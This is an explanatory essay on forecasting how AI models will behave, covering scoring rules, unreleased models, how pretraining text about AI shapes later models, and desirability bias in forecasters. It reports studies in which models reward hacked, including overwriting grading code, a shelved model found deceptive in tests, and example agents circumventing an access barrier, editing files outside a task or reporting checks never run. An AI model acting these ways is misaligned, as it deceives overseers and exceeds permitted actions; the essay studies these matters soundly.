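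For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a special scoring rule can make a forecaster's best-scoring report as close to honest as the company likes, provided the forecast's influence is limited. But the rule might have to pay millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee near-honest reports. In theory, then, a company could fix this problem for the first item in the paired questionnaire, which asks for one probability, but not for the second, which asks forecasters to divide 100 points among six ranges. These are mathematical results, supported by simulations with no human forecasters.

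Reducing the forecast's influence is more practical. The company can withhold forecasts from anyone who could alter the model until the test is over. If it needs the warning earlier, it can ask about a saved copy of the model. It could also announce a forecast, then ask the engineer for a new one that treats the team's reaction to the first as fixed, and repeat. In the example, a first forecast of 0.3 would lead to 0.15, then 0.225, then 0.1875, and eventually to 0.2.

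### Getting paid for a failure

A forecaster who works on the model can also make her forecast come true. Under the quadratic payment described earlier, an engineer who has reported a probability r of failure earns k(2r − 1) more if the model fails than if it passes. If she has reported 0.9 and k is $100, a failure is worth an extra $80 to her, and she might be able to cause one just by leaving a known bug unfixed. If she has reported 0.2, a pass is worth $60 more. That may encourage useful work, but it may also tempt her to coach the model on the test tasks.

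Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, looked for payments that never make it profitable to harm the principal, the person or company paying for the forecast. A simple way to do this here is to pay the engineer an extra k whenever the model passes. The bonus doesn't depend on her report, so reporting honestly is still best for her if every dollar is worth the same to her. A failure now earns her 2k(1 − r) less than a pass.

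The company would need to promise this bonus to every forecaster who could do damage. Shi and colleagues found that, in the worst case, the cost of this protection grows in proportion to the number of forecasters. For ten engineers and a k of $100, the bonuses would total only $1,000. But they would also give each engineer a new stake in the result, and so a new reason to use her score as insurance.

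Keeping forecasters away from the model avoids this. Sharadin's *Predicting and Preferring* recommends a similar separation in medicine, where researchers have proposed using AI to predict which treatment an incapacitated patient would want. A hospital shouldn't reward a doctor for the predictor's accuracy if the doctor can talk patients into agreeing with its predictions. Separation is harder when the predictor itself can influence people. Training rewards accuracy however the predictor achieves it, and Sharadin found no established way to show that a given model has no incentive to shape patients' preferences.

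### Models that never come out

A forecast about a model's behaviour after release can't be scored if the company never releases the model. One example would be a forecast of how often GPT-6.1 Astra would mislead ChatGPT users in its first month. OpenAI had expected to offer the model in ChatGPT and Codex but cancelled it, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

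Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company's public explanation concerned how the model had behaved, not what its staff had forecast. A stopped release leaves the same gap in the forecaster's record whether a forecast or a test stopped it.

Scoring only released models can reverse the ranking of two forecasters. Suppose one gives each of ten models a 30% chance of serious deception, and the other gives each a 0% chance. Internal tests find serious deception in three models, which the company shelves, and the other seven behave well after release. On the released models, the first forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.09 and the second has a perfect score of 0. On all ten, the first scores 0.21 and the second 0.30.

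The bias can also make a forecaster look complacent. Suppose every model has a 20% chance of failing, but a forecaster's random errors lead her to say 10% for half of them and 30% for the rest. If the company releases only the models with the lower forecasts, her public record will show forecasts of 10% and a failure rate of 20%, even though her forecasts for all the models averaged the correct 20%.

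### Random decisions and what can replace them

If only the forecast for the chosen option is scored, a forecaster may try to influence the choice, even if she has no other stake in it. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) describes a manager who will hire whichever of two developers, A or B, seems more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives A a 60% chance and B an 80% chance, and pays forecasters for improving these numbers. A forecaster believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If she says so, the manager hires B, whose number she has not improved, and she earns nothing. If she pretends that B is hopeless, the manager hires A, the worse developer, and she is paid for correcting A's number.

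*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) solves this with a decision scoring rule. The company gives every option some chance of being chosen, then divides the forecaster's usual score by the probability of the option it chose. If an option has probability d and its forecast would normally score s, the forecaster's expected score from it is d × (s/d) = s, however small d is, so she gains nothing by influencing the choice. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If any question might be chosen, and unlikely ones count for more, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

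The company has to act on the random choice. If it followed its forecasts 99% of the time, it would still have to release one in a hundred of the models it had meant to shelve. It would multiply the scores for those releases by 100, so a $100 payment would become $10,000. As such releases became rarer, the largest possible payment would grow without limit.

Few people would accept the release of a model its developer considers deceptive just to keep forecasters honest. Users would bear the harm, and withdrawing the model later might not undo it. A company could pretend to run the lottery, since forecasters respond to what they believe about it, but they would eventually notice that no model judged deceptive was ever released. Choosing at random is easier to defend when all the options are acceptable, such as two system prompts that have both passed review. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proves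 that the company can leave some options out of the lottery if several forecasters compete for a fixed total reward. The forecasters then have an incentive to be honest about the remaining options, which would not include a model the company would never release.

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists other remedies from this literature, including compensation rules like Boutilier's and scoring forecasts on a substitute outcome or on one measured before the decision. Internal test results can be measured before the release decision, and testers can finish the 200 runs on release candidate 3 whether or not the company releases it. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. Forecasts of those results could have been scored even though the model was never released.

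A good forecast of a test may still be a poor forecast of real use. Researchers can compare how often a behaviour occurs in tests and in real use for released models, but companies release the models that tested well, so the comparison may not hold for the ones they shelve. OpenAI's forecasts from simulated releases have the same limit, because OpenAI can check them only against models it has released. A fair record would list every forecast, including those that never resolved, and score forecasts of tests and of real use separately.

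### Text that reaches the next model

Release candidate 3 can't learn from a forecast published after its training ended, but a later model can, because the forecast may be in the text used for pretraining, the first stage of training. If that text contains many predictions that AI agents will hide problems, the model might learn to hide them.

Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested a version of this idea in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They generated two large sets of fictional documents about reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that violates the intent of the request. One set described a Claude that often did this, and the other described a Claude that never did. Neither set contained demonstrations of reward hacking. The researchers further trained several pretrained models on one set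 or the other, then gave them tasks with opportunities to reward hack.

In a model from the Haiku family, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after training on the first set and fell to 2.9% after training on the second. In the largest model of a separate series, it rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after the first set and fell to 3.5% after the second. Two smaller models each responded to only one of the sets. Realistic post-training removed most of the increase in the worst behaviour, such as overwriting the code that graded the model's answers, but left weaker effects on milder behaviour. Hu and colleagues called the work preliminary and warned that they had used an unnaturally large amount of text, all grouped at the end of pretraining.

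In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) mixed such text into pretraining from the start. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, and asked them to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of described situations.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the added documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
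|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added text on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added text on aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The benefit of the favourable text lasted through post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on favourable text chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model given extra text about misaligned AI unexpectedly also did better than the ordinary one after post-training, but Tice and colleagues found that adding such text in some other ways caused a lasting increase in misalignment.

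The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, had earlier doubted that the effect matters much in practice. It argued that post-training influences behaviour far more than pretraining does. It also argued that Anthropic's documents were much more prominent than ordinary web text, and that even simple post-training removed most of their effect. The group thought that adding one more story to a model's training data would make almost no difference, and that developers could filter out harmful text if necessary. It has a stake in this question because critics had told it that publishing scenarios about misaligned AI could help bring them about.

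The later experiment weakens the group's first argument, since text that made up only about 1% of pretraining had a large, lasting effect. But it supports the point about single documents. A 1,000-word forecast contains roughly 1,300 tokens (word fragments), so it would take about four million such forecasts to match the text that Tice and colleagues added. A forecast about a named model might have more effect than its length suggests, because a later model could take text about a specific model to be about itself, as one expert told the AI Futures Project. None of these experiments tested the effect of a single forecast or involved human forecasters whose preferences could be measured.

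### Intentions written as descriptions

Writing intentions as descriptions makes a specification easy to mistake for a forecast, but it may help in training. Hu and colleagues built their favourable documents around descriptive statements such as "Claude, Anthropic's flagship model, will NEVER reward hack". That forecast was wrong, because the Haiku model trained on those documents still hacked in 2.9% of its responses, but the training had brought the model closer to the description. A developer that trains models on its specification may therefore have a practical reason to write "does" where it means "should".

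Neither experiment compared "Claude never reward-hacks" with "Claude should never reward-hack", so it is unknown whether the grammar itself helps. The reasons given for a behaviour may matter too. Some of the favourable documents explained that following the user's intent was the best way to maximize reward. In the largest model, the share of responses with reasoning aimed at reward rose from 0.5% to 2.2%, even as reward hacking fell.

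For example, developers can specify that an agent tells users about missing files, and report separately that it failed to do so in 20% of test runs. If they worry that the next model will learn from that report, they can publish it but leave it out of the training data.

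## Testing whether a forecast was shaped by preference

The paired questionnaire records each engineer's forecast and hope for the same test, so an analyst can check whether the hope influenced the forecast. Before the results come in, the analyst can only see whether engineers give higher probabilities to the outcomes they want. Afterwards, the analyst can see whether they overestimated those probabilities, which is better evidence of bias but still not proof.

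### Panels that rate probability and desirability

In the Delphi method, experts who stay anonymous to one another answer the same questions over several rounds. After each round, they see a summary of the group's answers and can revise their own. According to *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001), panels seldom go beyond one or two repetitions.

Organizers traditionally ask how probable a development is, how much it would matter and how desirable it would be. *Preparing, conducting, and analyzing Delphi surveys* (Beiderbeck, Frevel and colleagues, 2021) describes a panel of 110 experts who forecast how COVID-19 would affect European football. For example, panellists estimated the probability that investors would own more of the clubs by 2022, and separately rated how desirable that would be from 1 to 5. The desirability question makes the form longer, and *A look into the future of blockchain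 technology* reports on a panel whose organizers left it out to avoid losing experts. Even so, only 28 of the 35 who answered the first round completed the second.

*Desirability bias in foresight* (Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht, 2011) analysed six Delphi studies in which panellists had rated both the probability and the desirability of future developments. Compared with neutral developments, which provided a baseline, panellists gave desirable developments higher probabilities and undesirable ones lower probabilities. *Warmth and competence predict overoptimistic beliefs for out-group but not in-group members*, a study of what people expect to happen to fictional characters, had no neutral events and acknowledges that this limited its conclusions about the size of any desirability bias.

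The gap shrank over successive rounds in the six studies but did not always disappear. Panellists may have been moving towards the group rather than correcting their own bias. Winkler and Moser (2016), in *Biases in future-oriented Delphi studies*, treat desirability bias as a problem of the initial estimates and the bandwagon effect, or following the majority, as a problem of the revisions. The bandwagon effect reduces the bias if one hopeful panellist says 70% and the rest say 40%, but it makes the group's answer worse if nine hopeful panellists say 70% and the tenth says 40%. Ecken and colleagues warned that decisions may suffer when experts share a strong desire for the same outcome, as the staff of an AI developer probably do before a launch.

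They also proposed adjusting each expert's probability after the survey according to how desirable that expert found the development. The adjusted figures were meant to complement the original ones, so that decision makers could see where and how much hopes might have affected the results. Beiderbeck and colleagues used this procedure on their football panel but found it laborious. They recommend simply correlating desirability with probability instead, or "partializing out" desirability, which means removing the part of each probability that the desirability rating predicts. All these methods use stated probabilities, not outcomes, so they can show that hopes and forecasts are correlated but not that the forecasts were wrong.

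Delphi panels on AI are fairly common, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions a review of 13 such studies from 2014 to 2024. But a panel can test for desirability bias only if it covers both outcomes that people like and outcomes they dislike. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a panel of 272 experts who disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. They assessed how severe the risks were, who was vulnerable and who was responsible. They didn't rate desirability, and if they had, nearly everyone would have rated every risk as very undesirable. The experts in *What will mobile and virtual work look like in the future?* gave desirability ratings that averaged close to neutral but varied widely, which suits the test much better.

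### What AI researchers expect and what they like

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public (1,110 in the paper's abstract) both questions. Each participant was given 15 scenarios drawn at random from 71, such as "In 10 years, AI explains its decisions". They rated how likely, risky and useful each scenario was, and whether it would be positive or negative if it came true. The last rating, which the researchers call value, is a reasonable measure of preference. Most of the experts worked in Germany, and half had five years' experience or less. Because they were academics rating AI in general, the survey doesn't show how a company's staff forecast their own model's behavior.

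The researchers averaged each person's likelihood ratings and, separately, their value ratings. Among experts, the two averages correlated at 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.54), so those who liked the scenarios more also tended to consider them more likely. Among the public, the correlation was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero.

The researchers also averaged each scenario's ratings and calculated the correlation across the 71 scenarios. It was 0.27 for experts (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.48) and 0.05 for the public (−0.18 to 0.28). This difference is less certain because the intervals overlap widely.

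Several scenarios concern how AI systems will behave. The ratings below run from −100 ("will not happen" or "negative") to 100 ("will happen" or "positive").

| In 10 years, AI ... | Experts: likelihood | Experts: value | Public: likelihood | Public: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| explains its decisions | 30 | 52 | 0 | 6 |
| acts according to moral concepts | 11 | 46 | −32 | −14 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | −51 | 18 | −46 |
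| considers humans as a threat | −47 | −78 | −12 | −43 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 67 | −59 | 13 | −33 |

Experts were more hopeful than the public about the first four rows, but they also thought AI was much more likely to favour some groups of people, which they disliked more than the public did. Of all 71 scenarios, they considered criminal misuse of AI the most likely, and they also disliked it most. Even if these experts' wishes influence their forecasts, they still expect some outcomes they dislike.

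Hope and fear could still have influenced the public's forecasts, even though the correlation between those forecasts and value was near zero. People who saw more benefit in the scenarios thought them more likely (a correlation of 0.14), but so did people who saw more risk (0.21). These tendencies would pull the correlation with value in opposite directions and could have cancelled out.

The correlations above come from the study's preprint. The peer-reviewed version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, appeared in *AI & Society* in April 2026. Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, summarizes the journal version and describes the same two groups and main results, including that benefits influenced the experts' value ratings about three times as strongly as risks did. She also notes that the survey took place in early 2023 and captured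 quick emotional reactions more than careful forecasts. The experts took a median of nine and a half minutes to give 75 ratings and answer some questions about themselves, which leaves less than eight seconds per rating. People who spend a week reading an agent's logs might be much less influenced by their preferences, or they might find more reasons to believe what they prefer.

### Why the correlation doesn't prove bias

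Developers work towards the behaviour they want, which often makes that behaviour more likely. The surveyed experts thought that AI would probably carry out medical diagnoses, which they liked, and probably would not make people lonely, which they would have disliked. Companies and governments pay researchers to build diagnostic systems but not to make people lonely, so an expert with no preference about either outcome could have given the same two answers.

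This matters even more for a single model. For example, a developer might train its coding agent to report missing files and not to delete a user's work. Its engineers would then expect the reporting they want to be common and the deletions they dislike to be rare. If the training has worked at all, even an engineer whose forecasts are perfectly accurate will give higher probabilities to the behaviour she wants.

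Expectations can influence preferences too. An engineer who has concluded that users will only get two-line reports may come to think that two-line reports are better. An analyst could partly check for this by asking new staff what they hope for and what they expect before they see any results, then asking for forecasts later. If expectations alone created the hopes, the early hopes should not predict the later forecasts after controlling for the early expectations.

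The correlation across people could arise even if nobody judged a scenario likelier because they liked it. An expert who happened to draw several scenarios that were both likely and pleasant would have high averages on both ratings, and some people tick towards the same end of every scale. It would be more useful to check whether each person gives higher probabilities to the scenarios they prefer.

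### Comparing errors with hopes

When outcomes are available, the analyst can subtract them from the forecasts and fit the line

error = a + b × desirability,

where the error is the forecast rate of a behaviour minus the observed rate. The intercept a is the average error for a behaviour the forecaster feels neutral about, and the slope b is how much the error rises with each step of desirability. A forecaster who overestimates everything equally has a positive a and a b of zero. One who overestimates what she wants and underestimates what she dislikes has a positive b.

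The table below shows invented data for one engineer. She rated each behaviour from −2 (very undesirable) to 2 (very desirable) and forecast how often release candidate 3 would do it in 200 runs.

| Behaviour | Desirability | Forecast (%) | Observed (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the missing file | 2 | 92 | 80 | 12 |
| Asks before deleting a file | 2 | 96 | 88 | 8 |
| Runs the tests before reporting | 1 | 70 | 66 | 4 |
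| Puts the total in a table | 0 | 43 | 40 | 3 |
| Writes the date in full | 0 | 56 | 57 | −1 |
| Repeats the whole request in its report | −1 | 26 | 28 | −2 |
| Edits files outside the task | −2 | 4 | 12 | −8 |
| Reports a check it never ran | −2 | 3 | 11 | −8 |

The desirability ratings add up to zero, which keeps the arithmetic short. The intercept is the average error, 8/8 = 1 point. For the slope, multiply each error by its desirability rating, add up the products and divide by the sum of the squared ratings:

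b = (24 + 16 + 4 + 0 + 0 + 2 + 16 + 16)/18 = 78/18 ≈ 4.3.

Each step up in desirability therefore adds about 4.3 percentage points to her error. For the most desirable behaviours, the line predicts that her forecasts will be roughly 10 points too high (1 + 2 × 4.3).

The same calculation on the forecast column gives a slope of 22.6 points per step of desirability. The observed rates also rise, by 18.2 points per step, because the developer has trained the model to do most of what she wants. Only the remaining 4.3 points are error, but to someone who had only her forecasts, the whole slope would look like severe wishful thinking.

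Eight behaviours are too few for a reliable estimate. Twenty engineers forecasting eight behaviours give the analyst 160 forecasts but only eight outcomes, and an unusual result on one of them, such as the missing-file test, would shift everyone's error in the same direction. The analyst therefore needs more behaviours as well as more people.

Forecasters have to rate desirability before they see any results. *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk* describes an experiment in which people estimated risks and then learned the actual statistics. They rated a statistic as more desirable the further it fell below their own estimate. For their own risk, the average correlation between the rating and the error was 0.50. They were rating the news rather than the event, but an engineer who rates omissions after learning the score could easily confuse the two. Her rating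 would then partly reflect her error, and the regression would show a relationship that didn't exist when she made the forecast.

### A forecaster who has read only the specification

A positive b can arise without any influence from wishes, because a forecaster may simply assume that the model works as designed. She then forecasts 100% for behaviours that the specification requires and 0% for those it forbids. If the agent breaks each rule in a fraction f of runs, required behaviours occur at a rate of 1 − f and forbidden ones at a rate of f. Her errors are then f for required behaviours and −f for forbidden ones. If she rates the required ones 1 and the forbidden ones −1, the regression gives

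b = [1 × f + (−1) × (−f)]/2 = f.

With a failure rate of 15%, b is 15 points per step. The slope measures only the failures she didn't know about, regardless of what she hoped for.

The engineer in the table could be a milder case. If a colleague with no stake in the model forecast 94% for the behaviours the specification requires most firmly and 4% for those it forbids, his errors would be nearly the same as hers. General overconfidence would also produce this pattern. Someone whose forecasts are always too close to 0% or 100% will overestimate common behaviours and underestimate rare ones, and in a well-trained model the common behaviours are mostly desirable.

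Ignorance doesn't always make b positive, though, because a forecaster who knows that models fail can allow for failures without knowing how often this one fails. In OpenAI's access-denied test, for example, a forecast that the agent would circumvent the barrier in 40% of runs would have overestimated good behaviour by 24 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and underestimated it by 21 points for GPT-6 Astra. Over many models, such errors should roughly cancel. A slope that stays positive over ten releases therefore suggests either a persistent wish or a forecaster who never learns to expect failures. A positive slope on a single release is weak evidence of either.

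The choice of behaviours can help separate the two explanations. The analyst could fit

error = a + b × desirability + c × specification,

where the last variable is 1 if the specification requires a behaviour, −1 if it forbids it and 0 if it is silent. If the forecaster relies on the specification, the errors should follow c, and if she is influenced by her hopes, they should follow b. But this works only if her hopes sometimes differ from the specification. She might find a required note about an identical copy of the file pointless, or badly want the agent to write short reports when the specification doesn't mention length. If she wants exactly what the specification requires, no amount of data will separate b from c.

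The test should also include some desirable behaviours that are rare and some undesirable ones that are common. An overconfident forecaster will underestimate the rare desirable behaviours, while a hopeful one will still overestimate them.

### Separating wishes from ignorance

Engineers at two companies could forecast both their own model and the other company's on the same tasks. Suppose both groups think that agents should mention missing files, and each overestimates how often its own company's model will do so by 12 percentage points and the other company's model by 5. The 5 points can't come from hopes for one's own product, so a general faith in specifications is a likelier cause. The extra 7 points might come from such hopes. They are hard to attribute to ignorance, because staff who know their own model's failures should make smaller errors on it.

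Still, A's engineers may hope that B's model does badly, which would lower their forecasts for it and exaggerate the gap. They may also have read more of their own company's documents about what its model is supposed to do. Giving everyone the same logs with the names removed would partly fix this, if nobody could recognize a model from its style.

Random assignment gives a cleaner comparison because it makes people's knowledge the same on average. The mock lawsuit described earlier worked this way. For the coding agent, researchers could recruit people with no connection to the developer and give them all the same specification and logs. They would pay half of them $50 if the agent omitted the missing file in at least 40 of 200 runs, and the other half $50 if it did so in fewer. If the second group forecast fewer omissions, the bonus must have caused the difference.

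The researchers would also pay for accuracy, so people with a bonus for few omissions might insure themselves by reporting a higher chance of many. This could hide part of a hopeful bias but could not create one. Announcing the bonuses to some people before they read the logs and to others only afterwards would also show whether the bias arises during reading, as most of it did in the lawsuit.

If forecasts have a standard deviation of 15 points, such an experiment needs about 140 people in each group to detect a difference of five points with 80% power, and about 390 to detect a difference of three. It would need fewer people if each person forecast many behaviours, with a randomly chosen bonus for each behaviour.

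Researchers could similarly have everyone write a system prompt for the agent, then randomly assign each person to forecast how the agent would behave under their own prompt or somebody else's. More favourable forecasts for people's own prompts would suggest bias, but could also reflect their knowledge of what they meant by each sentence and what they tried and rejected. To reduce that advantage, researchers could have two people write each prompt, then compare one writer's forecast with that of a stranger who had read all their notes and drafts and so knew nearly as much.

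Outsiders can also help when researchers can't assign anything at random. Suppose one group of outsiders reads only the specification, another reads the specification and the logs, and the developer's engineers have access to both. Suppose also that b is 15 points per step for the first group, 4 for the second and 9 for the engineers. The logs would have removed 11 points of error among outsiders by telling them about failures. The engineers had access to the same logs, so ignorance of failures is a poor explanation for why their b is 5 points higher than the second group's.

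This works only if the groups are otherwise similar. Outsiders with little experience of coding agents might misread the logs, and engineers might remember an earlier version that behaved better. Outsiders have hopes too, so they should rate desirability on the same form. If they care about honest agents as much as the engineers do, a difference in b points to something specific to the engineers, such as pride or owning shares, but doesn't identify which.

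### When a correction makes forecasts worse

An analyst who subtracts the relationship between an expert's hopes and her forecasts before outcomes are known can make the forecasts much less accurate. In the invented table, forecasts rise by 22.6 points for each step of desirability. Subtracting this trend would lower the forecast for mentioning the missing file from 92% to 47%, although the agent did so in 80% of runs. Across all eight behaviours, the root-mean-square error would grow from about 7 points to 27. The correction would remove the expert's bias along with most of what she correctly knew about how the developer had trained the model.

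A correction estimated from past errors is much safer but can still fail on a new model. Suppose the slope of the errors against desirability was b on the last model and would be b′ on the next one without correction. Subtracting b × desirability from the new forecasts leaves a slope of b′ − b. If b is positive, this is an improvement only when b′ is more than half of b. With a past slope of 4.3, the correction helps if the next slope is above about 2.2 and otherwise makes the forecasts worse.

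The slope could easily fall that far. If the team fixes the omissions and the engineer reads the new logs, she may correctly forecast that the next version will mention the missing file in 95% of runs, and the old correction would lower her forecast to 86%. A slope caused mostly by ignorance should shrink as soon as forecasters learn about the failures, but one caused by hope may last longer. So the analyst needs to know what caused the slope before deciding whether to reuse the correction.

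Researchers can test a correction by estimating it on some releases and comparing the Brier scores of the corrected and uncorrected forecasts on others. They should report the corrected figures beside the originals, as Ecken and colleagues intended for theirs, until the correction has improved forecasts for models they didn't use to estimate it.

Forecasters may also change their answers once they know about the correction. An engineer who wants the release could rate the mention of a missing file as neutral, and the analyst would then not correct her hopeful forecast.

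## How well people predict AI systems they build, instruct or train

None of the research below separately asked an AI company's staff what their model will do and what it should do, and then scored their forecasts. OpenAI has compared forecasts of its models' behaviour with how the models behaved after release, but it made those forecasts by simulation.

The evidence on insiders is therefore indirect. It comes from members of the public who wrote or read a chatbot's instructions, academic researchers who guessed the results of other people's experiments, and a few accounts of developers surprised by their own models. None of these studies recorded what the forecasters hoped for on each outcome, so they can show how accurate people were but not how much of the error came from their preferences.

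### Predicting a chatbot from one's own instructions

In the closest experiment, the forecasters had instructed the system but had not built or trained it. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, asked 80 American adults, recruited online, to design a chatbot for emotional support. Each participant wrote a system prompt of at least 100 characters. Before chatting with the chatbot, they predicted its character on eight scales from 0 to 10. Each scale ran from one trait to its opposite, such as from sycophantic (telling users what they want to hear) to honest. The chatbot ran on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model.

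The researchers compared the predictions with "persona scores" calculated from the model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, rather than with counts of how often the chatbots flattered users or made things up. For each trait, they had another model write 40 situations and five pairs of opposing system prompts, such as one asking for compassion and one for detachment. Llama produced 400 responses, a third model rated them, and the researchers discarded any that failed to show the intended trait. They then averaged the activations for each kind of response and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction that should represent the trait inside the model.

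If a stands for the activations at the end of a participant's prompt, the chatbot's score is

s = (a · b)/‖b‖,

which measures how far a extends in the direction b. The researchers divided this by the most extreme score they could get from prompts written to bring out the trait or its opposite, so that scores ran from −1 to 1. They converted the predictions to the same range, so that a rating of 8 out of 10 for honesty became 0.6. Finally, they compared the two ends of each scale separately. A chatbot with a score of −0.3 for empathy counted as 0.3 on "unempathetic" and 0 on "empathetic".

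The table gives the average error for each trait as Cohen's d, which here is the average difference (prediction minus score) divided by the standard deviation of those differences. Positive numbers mean participants overestimated the trait, and "n.s." marks errors that were not statistically significant.

| Scale | Error at one end | Error at the other end |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | Empathetic: 0.74 | Unempathetic: 0.01 (n.s.) |
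| Encouragement | Encouraging: 1.19 | Discouraging: −0.17 (n.s.) |
| Honesty | Honest: 1.06 | Sycophantic: −0.42 |
| Truthfulness | Truthful: 0.98 | Hallucinatory: 0.18 (n.s.) |
| Sociability | Social: 0.03 (n.s.) | Antisocial: 0.23 |
| Respect | Respectful: −0.29 | Toxic: no chatbot scored above zero |
| Humour | Funny: 1.04 | Serious: −1.82 |
| Formality | Casual: 1.06 | Formal: −0.35 |

The figure for "respectful" is recalculated from the test statistic, because the paper prints −0.17, which is the value for "discouraging".

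Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that could be analysed, but their predictions were positively correlated with the scores for all 15. For empathy the correlation was 0.68, so people who predicted more empathy generally had prompts that produced higher empathy scores.

### Whether the errors were optimism

Karny and colleagues concluded that participants had a "pronounced optimism bias", because they overestimated desirable traits and underestimated undesirable ones. The errors on empathy, encouragement, honesty and truthfulness fit this description, but participants also expected their chatbots to be slightly more antisocial and slightly less respectful than the scores indicated.

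The table also makes the evidence look more extensive than it is, because it covers 15 traits but participants gave only eight ratings. They gave one rating for honesty and sycophancy together, so anyone who moved it towards "honest" automatically predicted less sycophancy. The overestimate of honesty and the underestimate of sycophancy are therefore largely the same error. Of the eight ratings, four lean towards the better end, two lean slightly towards the worse end, and two concern humour and formality, which the researchers classed as neutral.

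Some of the largest errors were on neutral traits, and the largest of all was an underestimate of how serious the chatbot would be. Optimism about good behaviour can't explain that underestimate unless participants preferred a funny chatbot to a serious one. They may have, since they were designing a companion, but nobody asked them which traits they preferred. The researchers decided which traits were desirable, and participants said only at the end whether the chatbot as a whole had the character they wanted.

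Much of the apparent optimism could also come from matching two different scales. A score of 1 meant as honest as the most extreme prompts the researchers had generated, which participants had never seen. Suppose a participant expects her chatbot to be very honest and rates it 9, which becomes 0.8, but it scores 0.4. She would appear to have overestimated its honesty by 0.4, even if most people would call a chatbot with that score very honest. The researchers also found that shorter prompts produced more extreme scores for equivalent content. They had set the top of the scale with prompts of one to five sentences, so a participant who wrote a long, careful prompt might have lowered her chatbot's score without making it any less honest.

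A score of zero doesn't necessarily match a rating of 5 either. It means only that the activations don't extend in either direction along b, and people might not consider such a chatbot halfway between funny and serious. If the zero point for humour was in the wrong place, nearly everyone would appear to have expected too much humour. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings had only five steps on each side of the midpoint, which may have made predictions look more extreme than people intended.

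Three of the four ratings that looked optimistic were on the three scales with the least reliable scores. To check the scores, the researchers had a model write prompts that expressed each trait at five levels. The intended level explained between 73% and 90% of the variation in scores for empathy, sociability, formality, humour and toxicity, but only 56–57% for encouragement and sycophancy, and 34% for hallucination. The check compared scores with the levels the prompts were written to express, so it can't show how closely the scores matched what a chatbot went on to write.

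After ten minutes of conversation, participants gave an average rating of about 6 out of 7 when asked whether they had arrived at the character they wanted. Participants might have been more disappointed if the chatbots had been much less warm and honest than their designers predicted. But a sycophantic chatbot is pleasant to talk to, and ten minutes may be too short to notice the sycophancy.

Even if participants did expect too much honesty, they may not have known that a prompt asking for support can also produce flattery. It is hard to separate wishes from ignorance here, as it is with engineers who have read only the specification. The correlations are the more trustworthy result, because stretching a scale or moving its zero point doesn't change them. People who write instructions for a chatbot can tell to some extent how its character will depend on what they write, but it is much less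 certain whether they expect too much of it on average.

### Whether feedback made people more accurate

The experiment also showed a random 42 of the 80 participants a chart of their chatbot's scores before they started chatting. These participants liked the chart, but they revised their prompts no more often than the others and ended up with similar chatbots. They reported more trust in the chatbot afterwards (5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13). This was the only significant difference among ten comparisons of survey answers, and ten independent tests would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. Everyone had made their predictions before the chart appeared, so the experiment couldn't show whether the chart made predictions more accurate.

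*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tested this on 246 Americans with a larger version of Llama. Participants received two ready-made system prompts instead of writing their own, one for each session. One prompt was for an assistant and the other was for a bold, opinionated character willing to play any role. In each session, participants read the prompt, rated six traits from −10 to 10, chatted for ten minutes and rated the traits again. Nobody saw scores in the first session. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see no scores, a fixed chart based on the prompt alone, or a chart that changed after every message.

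The researchers measured the typical distance between a participant's six ratings and the model's six scores, after converting both to a range from −1 to 1. They call this calibration error, although participants did not state probabilities. In the first session, talking to the chatbot did not bring people's ratings closer to the scores. The average error before chatting was 0.57 for the assistant and 0.63 for the role-playing character. After chatting, it was 0.64 and 0.69, measured against the average scores during the conversation.

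It is hard to judge how large these errors are without a simple benchmark. If most scores were about 0.4 above or below zero, someone who left every rating at zero would have had an error of about 0.4 and beaten the average participant. The measure also can't be used to detect optimism, because it doesn't distinguish ratings that were too high from ones that were too low. The researchers did not ask participants which traits they wanted the chatbot to have.

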